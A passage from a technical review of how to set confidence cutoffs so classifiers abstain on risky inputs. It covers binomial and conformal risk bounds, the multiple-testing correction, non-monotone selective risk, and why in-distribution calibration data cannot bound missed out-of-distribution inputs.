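A developer with a labelled calibration set can use any confidence score, even one that isn't a true probability, because they can count the errors among the calibration examples that a cutoff accepts.

The observed error rate is not enough by itself. If a cutoff accepts 100 examples and two are wrong, the true selective risk could easily be 4%. For a cutoff fixed beforehand, the accepted examples are independent draws from the inputs it accepts, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution whose error probability is the selective risk. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound for k errors among m accepted examples is the value b that solves

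Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from m. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true rate is b. For two errors in 100 and δ = 5%, b is 6.2%. If the true rate were higher than that, so few errors would turn up less than 5% of the time. The bound is therefore too low for at most 5% of calibration sets.

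This reasoning fails if the developer tries many cutoffs and keeps the one that looks best, because each extra cutoff is another chance for a bad one to look good by luck. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, work through an extreme case in which the cutoffs' errors are independent. Suppose the target error rate is 10%, every cutoff has a true error rate of 15%, and a cutoff passes if it makes at most nine errors in 100 trials. A single cutoff passes 5.5% of the time. The chance that at least one passes is 68% with 20 cutoffs and 99.7% with 100. Cutoffs on a single score accept overlapping sets of examples, so their errors are correlated and the effect is weaker but still present.

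The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction. With F candidates, the developer computes each bound at δ/F instead of δ. The chance that at least one bound is too low is then at most δ, regardless of how the candidates depend on each other, so the developer can pick any candidate whose bound is at or below r*.

### The 2017 algorithm

Geifman and El-Yaniv combined the binomial bound with a binary search, so that the correction covers only a few trials. Their algorithm takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, n labelled examples, a target r* and a failure probability δ:

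1. Sort the examples by confidence score.
2. Set the number of rounds to log₂ n, rounded up, and divide δ by it. For 25,000 examples, there are 15 rounds.
3. Use the score in the middle of the current search range as a trial cutoff.
4. Count the examples it accepts and the errors among them, and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound at the reduced δ.
5. If the bound is below r*, continue in the lower half of the range. Otherwise, continue in the upper half.
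6. After the last round, return the final cutoff and its bound.

The guarantee applies to the returned bound, which can be above r* if the last trial failed, so the developer has to check that the bound is no higher than r*. The proof sketch also treats each trial cutoff as fixed in advance, although every cutoff after the first depends on errors already counted. Later studies avoid this problem by taking a list of candidate cutoffs from separate data and correcting for the whole list.

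The best-known result is for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs in a thousand classes. Geifman and El-Yaniv calibrated on about 25,000 images and tested on about as many others. They counted an answer as right if the correct class was among the network's top five predictions. With r* = 2% and δ = 0.1%, the system accepted 59% of the test images and got 1.9% of those wrong. When only the top prediction counted, the system accepted 26% at the same target.

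However, the published figures don't quite support the stated confidence. An error rate of 1.81% among about 14,800 accepted calibration images means about 269 errors. The Clopper–Pearson bound for that count is about 2.2% at δ = 0.1%, and 2.3% after correcting for 15 rounds, but the paper reports 2.0%. Applying the bound strictly would have required a slightly higher cutoff.

### The smallest sample that can pass

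Even a perfect record proves little if it is short. With no errors among m accepted examples, the binomial sum has a single term, and the bound is at or below r* only if

(1 − r*)ᵐ ≤ δ.

For r* = 10% and δ = 5%, this requires 29 examples, since 0.9²⁹ is 4.7% and 0.9²⁸ is 5.2%. The correction for several candidates raises the minimum, but only with the logarithm of their number:

| Target r* | One cutoff, δ = 5% | Ten cutoffs, δ = 10% | 315 rules, δ = 5% |
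|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 84 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 171 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 871 |

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives the figure of 44 for its own tests on language models. All of these numbers are counts of *accepted* examples, so a system that accepts half its inputs needs a calibration set about twice as large. They also apply only when none of the accepted examples is an error. For a single cutoff at r* = 5%, one error raises the minimum from 59 to 93, and two raise it to 124.

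### ShiftGuard's 315 rules

Gogulapati's November 2026 ShiftGuard study shows how much these minimums matter when labels are scarce. It compared five scores on one CIFAR-10 classifier. Two came from the softmax output: the largest probability and the entropy, which is low when one class dominates. The third was the distance from the classifier's internal features for an image to the average features of the predicted class. The fourth combined the first two scores, and the fifth combined all three.

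For each score, Gogulapati took 21 candidate cutoffs from a separate set of 1,000 images, then tested them with 250, 500 and 1,000 calibration images. That makes 5 × 21 × 3 = 315 rules, each with a Clopper–Pearson bound at 0.05/315. For each score and calibration size, the study kept the passing rule that accepted the most calibration images. The results on 10,000 test images at r* = 5% were:

| Score | Accepted, 250 calibration images | Accepted, 500 | Accepted, 1,000 | Observed error, 1,000 |
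|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 70.79% | 80.36% | 84.80% | 2.06% |
| Entropy | 70.84% | 80.56% | 84.82% | 2.05% |
| Softmax and entropy | 70.84% | 80.55% | 84.79% | 2.05% |
| Feature distance | no rule passed | no rule passed | 61.96% | 1.65% |
| All three signals | no rule passed | 67.67% | 80.61% | 2.21% |

The failures at 250 images follow from the minimum sample size. To pass at this correction, a rule needs at least 171 accepted images with no errors, or 220 with one. A cutoff that accepts about 71% of 250 images can therefore pass only if it lets through no errors.

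Among the 70% of test-set answers that entropy ranked most trustworthy, 0.61% were wrong. At that error rate, the chance of 175 right answers in a row is about one in three. The chance is about 6% for the three-signal score, which had 1.59% errors, and about 2% for distance, which had 2.24%. Those two scores were likely to fail, as they did, but entropy was somewhat lucky to pass and could easily have had no usable cutoff with a different 250 images.

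The observed errors are far below 5% partly because the correction is severe. With 1,000 calibration images, the entropy rule accepted 846 and got 15 wrong. The corrected bound on its selective risk was 4.03%, but it would have been about 2.7% for a single rule fixed in advance. Gogulapati suggests that a smaller family of rules or a sequential test might accept more images.

One such procedure tests the cutoffs in an order fixed beforehand, starting with the highest, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full δ, because a bad cutoff can pass only if the first bad one in the order passes, which happens with probability at most δ. The starting cutoff has to accept enough examples to pass, or the procedure stops immediately.

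ShiftGuard used one training run, one dataset and one network design, so its results don't show which score is best in general. The differences among the three softmax-based scores are too small to be meaningful. The study tested no shifted or corrupted images, and its bounds apply only to images from the calibration source.

### When a higher cutoff makes the accepted answers worse

Selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, can rise when the cutoff is raised. If 100 accepted answers include ten errors and a higher cutoff rejects only ten correct answers, the error rate rises from 10% to 11.1%.

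*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a population where this happens on a large scale. Ranked from most to least confident, the first 10% of answers are all right, the next 10% all wrong, the next 40% all right and the last 40% all wrong.

| Share accepted, most confident first | Selective risk |
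|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 16.7% |
| 100% | 50% |

With r* = 20%, accepting 10% or 60% of inputs keeps the error rate within the limit, but accepting 30% does not. A binary search may stop at the cutoff that accepts 10% and miss the one that accepts 60%, so the system abstains on inputs it could have answered within the limit. More seriously, a popular family of calibration methods relies on errors changing in only one direction as the cutoff moves.

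### Bounds that hold on average

Conformal risk control extends the rank argument behind conformal p-values to other kinds of loss. Like the basic quantile guarantee, and unlike the Clopper–Pearson bounds, its bound holds only on average over calibration sets. For example, a method meets a 5% target on average if it gives half of all developers a cutoff with a 2% error rate and the other half a cutoff with an 8% error rate, at equal acceptance rates. A bound with δ = 5% would rule this out because it lets at most 5% of developers exceed the target, though it doesn't limit how high their error rates can be.

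The standard version of conformal risk control requires a loss that never decreases when the cutoff is lowered. The share of *all* inputs that receive a wrong answer meets this requirement because lowering the cutoff can only add wrong answers, but selective risk does not. Chen and Li use this share for language models that solve mathematics problems under a limit on output length. They compute confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the least likely parts of its answer.

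With 300 calibration problems and a target of 6.5%, multiplying 301 by 0.065 and rounding down gives 19. The cutoff is then the lowest that accepts at most 18 wrong calibration answers. By exchangeability, the chance that the next problem gets a wrong answer and the answer is accepted is at most 19/301, or 6.3%. This guarantee holds only on average, and the rate on the test problems met its target in 28 of 36 settings.

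Selective risk can be high even when the share of wrong answers among all inputs is low. On Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, the language model Qwen3-8B submitted wrong answers to 30.3% of problems before calibration and 5.8% afterwards. Right answers fell from 29.3% to 16.7%, so about 26% of the answers it still submitted were wrong. This last figure matters to a user who sees only those answers. When Chen and Li tried to bound selective risk itself with probability 1 − δ, only 3 of 72 combinations of model, length limit and target passed on Omni-MATH, all at a target of 30%.

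To control selective risk on average, recent papers rewrite it as a running total over the calibration answers, taken from most to least confident. Each right answer subtracts the target error rate r* from the total, and each wrong one adds 1 − r*. The total is at or below zero exactly when the error rate so far is at most r*. *LEC* (2025), short for linear expectation constraints, applies this idea to question answering and reports error rates consistently below target. It checks every calibration score as a possible cutoff and chooses the lowest one at which the total is −1 or less.

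The population with four bands is a counterexample to this rule. With 25 calibration examples and r* = 20%, Wang and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on *LEC*, calculated an exact selective risk of 20.8%, slightly above the limit guaranteed by the published theorem. The proof swaps the new input with a calibration example, as the rank argument does, but the swap isn't justified here because the cutoff was fitted to the calibration examples and not to the new input. Without a one-directional loss, nothing limits the resulting error. In experiments on three question-answering datasets, the rule's overall error rate exceeded the target in 21 of 60 settings.

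Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, measures that error by how much the result changes when one example is removed from the data. If the average loss changes by at most β, the developer can aim for r* − β instead of r*. On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% error target, he estimated β at 0.006 by resampling the calibration set. The correction raised accuracy from just under 90% to just over it. There is no proof yet that the resampling estimate is valid.

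Wang and colleagues add that an excess of β in the average loss raises selective risk by β divided by the acceptance rate. A β of 0.006 raises selective risk by 0.7 percentage points if the system accepts 90% of inputs, and by 6 points if it accepts 10%.

Aldirawi and colleagues instead bound the excess loss in terms of the number of candidate cutoffs. With 100 candidates and 1,000 calibration examples, the bound is 5.6 percentage points. Doubling the number of candidates raises it only to 6.1, while using 10,000 examples with the original 100 candidates lowers it to 1.8. They also prove that the excess can grow at the same rate as the bound, in proportion to the square root of log(candidates)/n, where n is the number of calibration examples, so a better proof for the same rule wouldn't remove it.

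Wang and colleagues avoid the excess by starting from a cutoff with room to spare. They use separate labelled data to find a high cutoff whose average loss is, with probability 1 − δ, at most −η. Fresh calibration data may then lower the cutoff by at most h calibration scores. A new input lands among those h places with probability at most h/(n + 1), and accepting it adds at most 1 − r* to the loss. Apart from a small correction for samples in which even the starting cutoff looks bad, the average stays at or below zero if

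(1 − r*)h/(n + 1) ≤ η.

In one of their examples, n is 2,738, r* is 20% and η is 0.0806, so the search may go down 275 scores.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with a plain test of 20 fixed cutoffs, using the binomial bound and a Bonferroni correction. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with the model Qwen2.5-32B and r* = 20%, their method accepted 77.5% of questions at 7.8% error. The plain test accepted 99.9% at 16.0% error with the same number of labels. Across 60 settings, the plain test accepted more questions in 51 and fewer in six. Its guarantee also applies to the specific cutoff chosen, while the guarantee for their method is an average over the final calibration data. Wang and colleagues concede that the plain test may be preferable for a system that will run with one fixed cutoff.

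## Substitutes for novel inputs when tuning the cutoff

A developer who chooses a cutoff from in-distribution data alone cannot account for the miss rate, because the calibration set contains no novel inputs. The developer can try to fill this gap with substitutes, which are easily obtained examples that might score the way novel inputs will. For each candidate cutoff τ, the developer measures the false-rejection rate on familiar examples and the miss rate on the substitutes, then keeps the cutoff with the best combination of the two.

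The detection error is the average of the two rates. A cutoff that rejects 10% of familiar inputs and accepts 20% of the substitutes has a detection error of 15%. The cutoff with the lowest detection error also has the highest Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two rates. Both measures weight the two rates equally, but a developer can weight them differently if one kind of error does more harm.

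As with a quantile cutoff, the familiar inputs used to set the cutoff have to be ones that weren't already used to tune the classifier. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, tested this on classifiers that sort users' requests by intent. On CLINC, which covers 150 intents, they first chose cutoffs with the same validation requests used to tune the classifier, plus 100 real out-of-scope requests. For a score that measured a request's similarity to its closest match among the validation requests, the overall test accuracy was only 52.3%, because each validation request was its own perfect match, while new requests had to match a different request. Reserving a third of the familiar validation requests for the cutoff raised the accuracy to 91.8%. Accuracy with the softmax score rose only from 90.1% to 90.9%.

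### The classifier's own mistakes

The easiest substitutes to obtain are held-out examples that the classifier gets wrong. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) reasoned that a network should have low confidence both in its mistakes and on novel inputs. A cutoff that separates right answers from wrong ones might therefore reject novel inputs too.

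They tried this with three networks trained on CIFAR-10, using images from three other photo collections as the novel inputs. One score was the softmax probability, and the other was a confidence value that the network learned to output alongside its prediction. The table gives the detection error on the novel images:

| Network | Score | Cutoff tuned on novel images | Cutoff tuned on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
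| DenseNet | Softmax | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| DenseNet | Learned confidence | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| WideResNet | Softmax | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| WideResNet | Learned confidence | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| VGG13 | Softmax | 11.7% | 12.3% |
| VGG13 | Learned confidence | 9.1% | 10.8% |

Tuning on mistakes instead of novel images made the softmax cutoffs only slightly worse. It hurt the learned confidence more, enough on DenseNet that it fell behind softmax. In every test, the cutoff tuned on mistakes was higher than the best cutoff for novel images, which is why DeVries and Taylor call mistakes a "conservative proxy". The higher cutoff catches at least as many novel inputs but also rejects more familiar ones. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single familiar dataset.

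An accurate classifier also makes few mistakes to use in tuning the cutoff. With an error rate of 4%, a calibration set of 1,000 examples contains about 40 mistakes. If a cutoff accepts half of them, the estimated acceptance rate for mistakes has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

An inaccurate classifier has the opposite problem, because the inputs it gets wrong are in-distribution. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) applies the method to arc welding, choosing the cutoff that maximises Youden's J between right and wrong predictions on validation data. The best model was right about 65% of the time, so a cutoff that caught every mistake would flag at least about 35% of ordinary welds as novel. That may be tolerable here, since a flag only triggers retraining. In a simulated production run, the system retrained at 17 of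 53 stages and eventually performed about as well as one that retrained at every stage.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, explain how a classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs can be misleading substitutes for novel inputs. Suppose a classifier sees one number per input, and its two classes follow bell curves centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Mistakes cluster around 0, where the curves overlap and the top softmax probability is low. A novel input at 0 also gets a low top probability. A novel input at 6 is four standard deviations from the centre of the nearer class, but its top probability is above 0.999999, compared with 0.9997 at that centre. A cutoff high enough to reject it would also reject practically every familiar input.

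Scores designed to detect novelty can catch some of these distant inputs, but they tend to be worse at detecting mistakes. Zhu and colleagues set cutoffs for a CIFAR-10 network so that 95% of correct answers were accepted. The softmax cutoff also accepted 43% of the mistakes, and the energy cutoff accepted 54%. A developer who tunes an energy cutoff on mistakes is therefore tuning it to detect errors that the energy score detects poorly.

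### Held-out classes, noise and altered images

A known class can stand in for an unknown one if the network never sees it during training. *The Extreme Value Machine* (2015) recommends choosing the cutoff this way. The developer leaves out some of the training classes, looks for the cutoff that best balances accuracy on the remaining classes against rejection of the omitted ones, and repeats this with other classes left out.

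Mondal and colleagues built a fuller procedure on this idea in February 2026, but they tune the detector's internal settings, not the cutoff. ReAct, for example, caps unusually large values inside the network before computing a confidence score, and someone has to choose the cap. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Pick M classes at random and remove them from the training data.
2. Train a new copy of the network on the remaining classes.
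3. Repeat with other random choices of M classes.
4. For each network, draw several tuning sets with equal numbers of images from the kept and removed classes.
5. Search for the detector settings with the highest average AUROC over all these sets.
6. Do this for several values of M, and keep the value whose settings do best on freshly drawn images.
7. Use those settings with the original network, which knows all the classes.

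Removing too few classes gives a narrow sample of possible novel inputs, while removing too many produces networks that differ too much from the original. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues tried removing one to five classes, with ten random selections for each number, which meant training 50 extra networks. They concede that this would take a lot of compute for large language models.

One study compared held-out classes with two substitutes that are easier to obtain: images of pure random noise and familiar images with small adversarial changes. *Catalyst* (2026) still uses noise for this purpose, adding it to familiar validation images to choose the level at which its detector caps activations.

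Held-out classes helped most when the detector had many settings. PLF, which has seven, reached its highest AUROC when tuned on them in 10 of 12 tests with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. When CIFAR-100 was familiar and handwritten digits were novel, PLF scored 51.8% after tuning on noise, barely better than guessing, and 78.7% after tuning on held-out classes. Most of that gain came from avoiding noise, since tuning on adversarial images gave 76.6%. On the full ImageNet collection with a ResNet-50 network, held-out classes gave the best result in three of PLF's five tests according to the results table, but in all five according to the text.

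Detectors with a single setting gained little from held-out classes. KNN, which measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example, needs only a value for k. With CIFAR-10 as familiar data and CIFAR-100 as novel data, it scored 89.60% when tuned with held-out classes and 89.55% with either of the other two substitutes. ASH, which also has one setting, did best with adversarial images in four of five ImageNet tests with ResNet-50, and held-out classes gave the best result in none of them.

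Mondal and colleagues expected held-out classes to be hard examples, so that a detector able to recognise them would also recognise stranger inputs. They compared tuning on held-out classes with tuning on real novel images, using five detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet. The results only partly support their expectation. In the ImageNet tests, held-out classes gave the higher AUROC in eight of ten comparisons on novel inputs that resemble the familiar ones, usually by a small margin, but the lower AUROC in all ten on more distant inputs. For example, replacing real novel images with held-out classes raised PLF's AUROC on the full ImageNet from 76.8% to 78.1% on similar inputs but lowered it from 95.3% to 91.9% on distant ones. The real tuning images had an advantage on distant inputs there, because they came from one of the collections in that test. In the CIFAR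 tests, held-out classes gave the higher AUROC in four of ten comparisons on each kind of input.

The procedure still doesn't determine the cutoff, because AUROC doesn't depend on it. A cutoff from the retrained networks wouldn't carry over to the original network, but a developer could find the false-rejection rate that gives the best balance on the held-out classes, then set the original network's cutoff at that quantile of its own calibration scores.

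### Outliers from other datasets

Existing datasets supply many outliers. For instance, someone building a classifier for handwritten digits could tune its cutoff on pictures of clothing. But a good result on clothing doesn't show that the cutoff works on other novel inputs. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) measures how well tuning carries over to other outliers by using three datasets: one of familiar inputs, one of outliers for tuning and one of different outliers for testing.

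To test a softmax cutoff, Shafaei and colleagues trained a network on the familiar data and chose the τ that best separated familiar validation images from a set of tuning outliers. They then measured how accurately that cutoff separated familiar test images from a second set of outliers. The two groups had equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. They tested each method on all 308 compatible combinations of three datasets. For comparison, they also ran the usual test, which uses the same kind of outliers for tuning and testing, on 46 pairs of datasets.

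A network trained directly to tell familiar images from the tuning outliers was almost perfect at that task, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on the third dataset. The methods with the most freedom to fit the tuning outliers generally had the most inflated results in the two-dataset test. A single cutoff on a fixed score has much less freedom but was still unreliable. On larger and more varied images, the methods averaged between about 60% and 78%, and ODIN, the adjusted softmax score, was usually the best.

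Shafaei and colleagues recommend tuning on the widest variety of outliers available, but a later experiment on cutoffs is a reason to be careful with that advice.

### Twenty-four monitors and nine threats

Dang and colleagues compared ways to build the tuning set for systems meant to reject wrong answers, whether or not the input is novel. They take this aim from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), which points out that a good novelty detector would also reject unfamiliar images that the classifier gets right.

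The study combined three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN), two network designs and four confidence scores, which makes 24 monitors. The scores were the softmax probability, energy and two measures of how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. Each monitor faced nine "threats", or sources of error. Three were novel datasets, three were changes to familiar images (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three were adversarial attacks. For each of the 216 pairs of monitor and threat, Dang and colleagues built four tuning sets:

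- in-distribution data only
- in-distribution data and the target threat
- in-distribution data and the eight other threats
- in-distribution data and all nine threats

They always tested the cutoff on fresh in-distribution images and fresh examples of the target threat.

The study describes cutoffs by three rates. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the system rejects, specificity is the share of right answers that it accepts, and precision is the share of rejected answers that were wrong. The first criterion for choosing a cutoff was F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. In 116 of 864 runs, the cutoff chosen this way rejected every test image.

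This can happen when wrong answers dominate the tuning set. If they make up 80% of it, rejecting everything gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 80% and an F1 of 0.89, which a more useful cutoff may not beat. Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to keep F1 but over-sample the smaller group until the two were similar in size. The other was to use the geometric mean of recall and specificity,

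g-mean = √(recall × specificity),

which is zero when the system rejects everything. Over-sampled F1 generally produced stricter cutoffs with higher recall, while g-mean produced fewer false rejections. With only in-distribution data to tune on, g-mean gave better cutoffs even when judged by F1.

The best tuning set was in-distribution data plus examples of the target threat alone. Adding the target's examples to those of the eight other threats made no significant difference, probably because the other examples diluted them.

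A developer who doesn't know the target threat has to decide whether to add generic threats to the tuning data. Adding them helped when the criterion was over-sampled F1 and hurt when it was g-mean, so Dang and colleagues compared the better version of each option. In-distribution data alone, tuned by g-mean, did better on g-mean (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰) and did not differ significantly on F1 (p = 0.2). They therefore recommend using only in-distribution data when the threat is unknown. The wrong answers in that tuning set are the classifier's ordinary mistakes, so this result is also evidence for the substitute that DeVries and Taylor proposed.

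They also tested the usual 95% rule, applied here so that 95% of right answers pass. It did worse than tuning by g-mean on F1 and g-mean with all four tuning sets. It did better on precision and specificity, which follows from its strict limit on false rejections. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a rejection does, as one of the study's examples shows. In this example, a CIFAR-10 network is under adversarial attack by the fast gradient sign method, and the score is a distance between features. The AUROC is 84.8% in every row because only the cutoff changes.

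| Criterion | Tuning set | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | g-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g-mean | In-distribution only | 90.9% | 68.1% | 0.787 |
| g-mean | With target threat | 87.9% | 71.3% | 0.791 |
| g-mean | With other threats | 61.3% | 84.3% | 0.719 |
| Over-sampled F1 | In-distribution only | 97.1% | 54.9% | 0.730 |
| Over-sampled F1 | With target threat | 90.9% | 68.1% | 0.787 |
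| Over-sampled F1 | With other threats | 93.7% | 64.9% | 0.780 |

The g-mean cutoff set on in-distribution data is nearly as good as the one tuned on the attack, but it rejects 32% of correct answers. A service that can reject at most 5% of them couldn't use it.

Dang and colleagues use this case to explain why tuning on generic threats misplaces the cutoff. The mixture includes attacks that are almost invisible but cause confident mistakes, and heavily altered images that the classifier still gets right with low confidence. The scores of right and wrong answers therefore spread out and overlap more. The g-mean criterion then lowers the cutoff so that the system rejects fewer low-confidence right answers, but the system catches only 61% of the wrong answers on ordinary images and those altered by the attack. Over-sampled F1 puts more weight on catching mistakes, so the confident mistakes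 push its cutoff too high.

This explanation applies less well to novelty detection. A mixture made up only of novel classes contains no right answers, so it can't lower the cutoff in the same way. The study averages over all nine threats and leaves possible differences between kinds of threat to later work. Its finding against generic threats therefore doesn't rule out Shafaei and colleagues' advice to tune on varied outliers when the aim is to catch novel classes.

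### What a substitute has to match

Substitutes can look different from novel inputs, as long as the cutoff accepts them at least as often as it accepts real novel inputs. The miss rate measured on the substitutes is then a conservative estimate of the miss rate on real novel inputs. The misclassified familiar inputs in DeVries and Taylor's experiment seem to have worked as substitutes for roughly this reason.

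Noise is often a poor substitute for novel inputs because it is too easy to reject. DeVries and Taylor trained a DenseNet on images of house numbers and set a cutoff on its learned confidence score that wrongly rejected 5% of house numbers. At that cutoff, the network accepted 0.1% of uniform noise images but 14.0% of cropped photographs of scenes. A developer who tested only on noise would have expected almost no misses, and testing on more noise would have made the estimate more precise without correcting it.

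Real objects can also be poor substitutes if they resemble the wrong things. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for everything else that was trained on cups and skyscrapers. The third class worked on bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A cutoff tuned on cups and skyscrapers could fail in the same way.

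Sometimes even perfect substitutes wouldn't help, because the score can't separate novel inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers assigned about the same confidence to novel pictures of striped textures as to familiar photographs. A cutoff that rejects 5% of the familiar photographs therefore accepts about 95% of the striped textures.

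## Why in-distribution data cannot bound the rate of missed novel inputs

A cutoff τ accepts every input that scores at or above it, whether familiar or novel. If all the members of a novel class score above τ, the system accepts them all and the miss rate is 100%. The calibration set can't rule this out, because it contains only familiar inputs and would be the same whatever the novel ones were like.

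Collecting more calibration examples doesn't help bound the miss rate. Even a developer who knew the exact distribution of familiar scores would know only what fraction of familiar inputs fall below each possible τ. That fraction is enough for the false-rejection guarantee, whose proof compares one familiar input with others. But to guarantee a miss rate below 100% for every possible novel source, the developer would have to set τ above every score that a novel input can reach. Novel images can get softmax scores as high as any familiar image's, so the system would have to reject everything. The striped textures in Li and colleagues' tests come close to this worst case.

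### A limit set by how much the scores overlap

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Take the set of scores that the system rejects. Familiar inputs land in it with probability at most α, so novel inputs land in it with probability at most α plus the total variation distance (TV) between the two score distributions:

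detection rate ≤ α + TV, and so miss rate ≥ 1 − α − TV.

The limit applies to any rule that uses only the score, including one that also rejects unusually high scores. A better score can increase the distance between the scores of familiar and novel inputs, but never beyond the distance between the inputs themselves.

Suppose the scores of familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For α = 5%, the cutoff is −1.645. The table shows four possible sources of novel inputs, whose scores also have a standard deviation of 1.

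| Centre of novel scores | TV | Upper limit on detection | Detected at τ = −1.645 | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.866 | 91.6% | 91.2% | 8.8% |
| −1 | 0.383 | 43.3% | 25.9% | 74.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| +1 | 0.383 | 43.3% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The cutoff, the false-rejection rate and everything else the developer could learn from the calibration set are the same in every row. Novel scores centred at +1 are as far from the familiar scores as those centred at −1, but on the high side, so a cutoff that rejects low scores catches almost none of them.

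Now suppose that novel scores are centred at −1 and that the contamination rate π, the share of novel inputs in the stream, is 1%. Out of 10,000 inputs, the system rejects 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones and 26 of the 100 novel ones, and accepts the other 74 novel inputs. Only 5% of the rejected inputs are novel. The overall rejection rate is 5.2%, compared with 5.0% if there were no novel inputs. The developer would be unlikely to notice this difference, because with 1,000 calibration examples the true false-rejection rate varies by about 0.7 percentage points from one calibration set to another.

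### Miss rates measured at the 95% cutoff

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) warn in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* that a cutoff accepting 95% of familiar inputs can miss 60% to 96% of novel inputs. They credit these figures to OpenOOD, a benchmark that Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced. The OpenOOD paper reports only AUROC, and the miss rates are in an accompanying spreadsheet.

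*Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports some results for the same benchmark. With ImageNet as the familiar data, five scores missed an average of 61% to 73% over four collections of similar but novel images. The energy score missed 73% and the maximum logit 72%. On one of these collections, ImageNet-O, the five scores missed 96% to 100%, but its creators had picked images that fool a standard classifier. On iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, they missed 27% to 54%. The range of 60% to 96% is therefore realistic for hard tests, but it doesn't cover all of them.

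Yang and colleagues call novel data "near" if only its classes differ from the familiar ones, and "far" if its style is obviously different too. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, other small photographs of objects are near and handwritten digits are far. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a later version of the benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) sorted the novel data for ImageNet by how hard it was to detect, so the near group there is harder partly by construction. The 2022 paper also counts familiar inputs as positives, while the 2023 paper counts novel ones, so "FPR@95" is a miss rate in the 2022 paper but a false-rejection rate in the 2023 one.

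*OODD* (2025) reports miss rates when 95% of familiar inputs pass. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its detector missed 36% of novel inputs near that data and 17% of those far from it. The detector used more than in-distribution data, since it builds a dictionary of apparently novel features while in use.

*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a detector based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The table gives the detector's "FPR95", which is a miss rate if the paper counts familiar inputs as positive, as *OODD* does. The last column gives the miss rate at the same AUROC if the scores of familiar and novel inputs followed normal curves of equal width.

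| Familiar images | Novel images | AUROC | Miss rate | Two-normals estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO (near) | 84.2% | 60.9% | 59% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 96.7% | 18.2% | 17% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 84.2% | 60.1% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits (far) | 99.97% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 91.8% | 37.3% | 37% |

The simple model fits these results surprisingly well, but it won't fit every detector, because detectors with equal AUROCs can have very different miss rates. In these results, even an AUROC of 84% corresponds to missing about three novel images in five. As with ODIN, the miss rate at a single cutoff depends heavily on the novel data. On ImageNet, it is far higher for NINCO, a hand-checked collection of objects from outside ImageNet's classes, than for textures.

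Simpler scores can do worse. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports FPR95 averaged over five novel collections. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the average was 45% for the softmax score, 38% for energy and 37% for the maximum logit. With CIFAR-100, it was about 80% for all three. The paper's own method, DART, reached 16% on ImageNet and 33% on CIFAR-100, but it learned from unlabelled test batches in which half the images were novel. DART also relies on the novel images in a batch resembling each other, and its AUROC was only 68% when all five novel collections were mixed together.

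A developer can't expect a miss rate from one of these tables to hold after launch. Vishwakarma and colleagues point out that the rate changes whenever the novel inputs change, even if the familiar ones stay the same.

### Why a better learning algorithm does not remove the problem

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, prove that without restrictions on the sources, no algorithm can learn from familiar examples alone a rule that works about as well as possible on every novel source.

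In their setting, an algorithm receives n labelled familiar examples and returns a rule that either names a known class or rejects the input. The risk is the rule's average loss on a stream with an unknown share π of novel inputs. Detection is learnable if, as n grows, some algorithm's expected risk approaches that of the best available rule at a rate that holds for every permitted combination of familiar source, novel source and π.

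If every combination is permitted, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all the available rules reject the same inputs. The normal curves centred at 0 and −1 show why. Ignore mistakes between known classes and count each wrong acceptance or rejection as one error:

- If π is 0, the best rule accepts everything and makes no errors.
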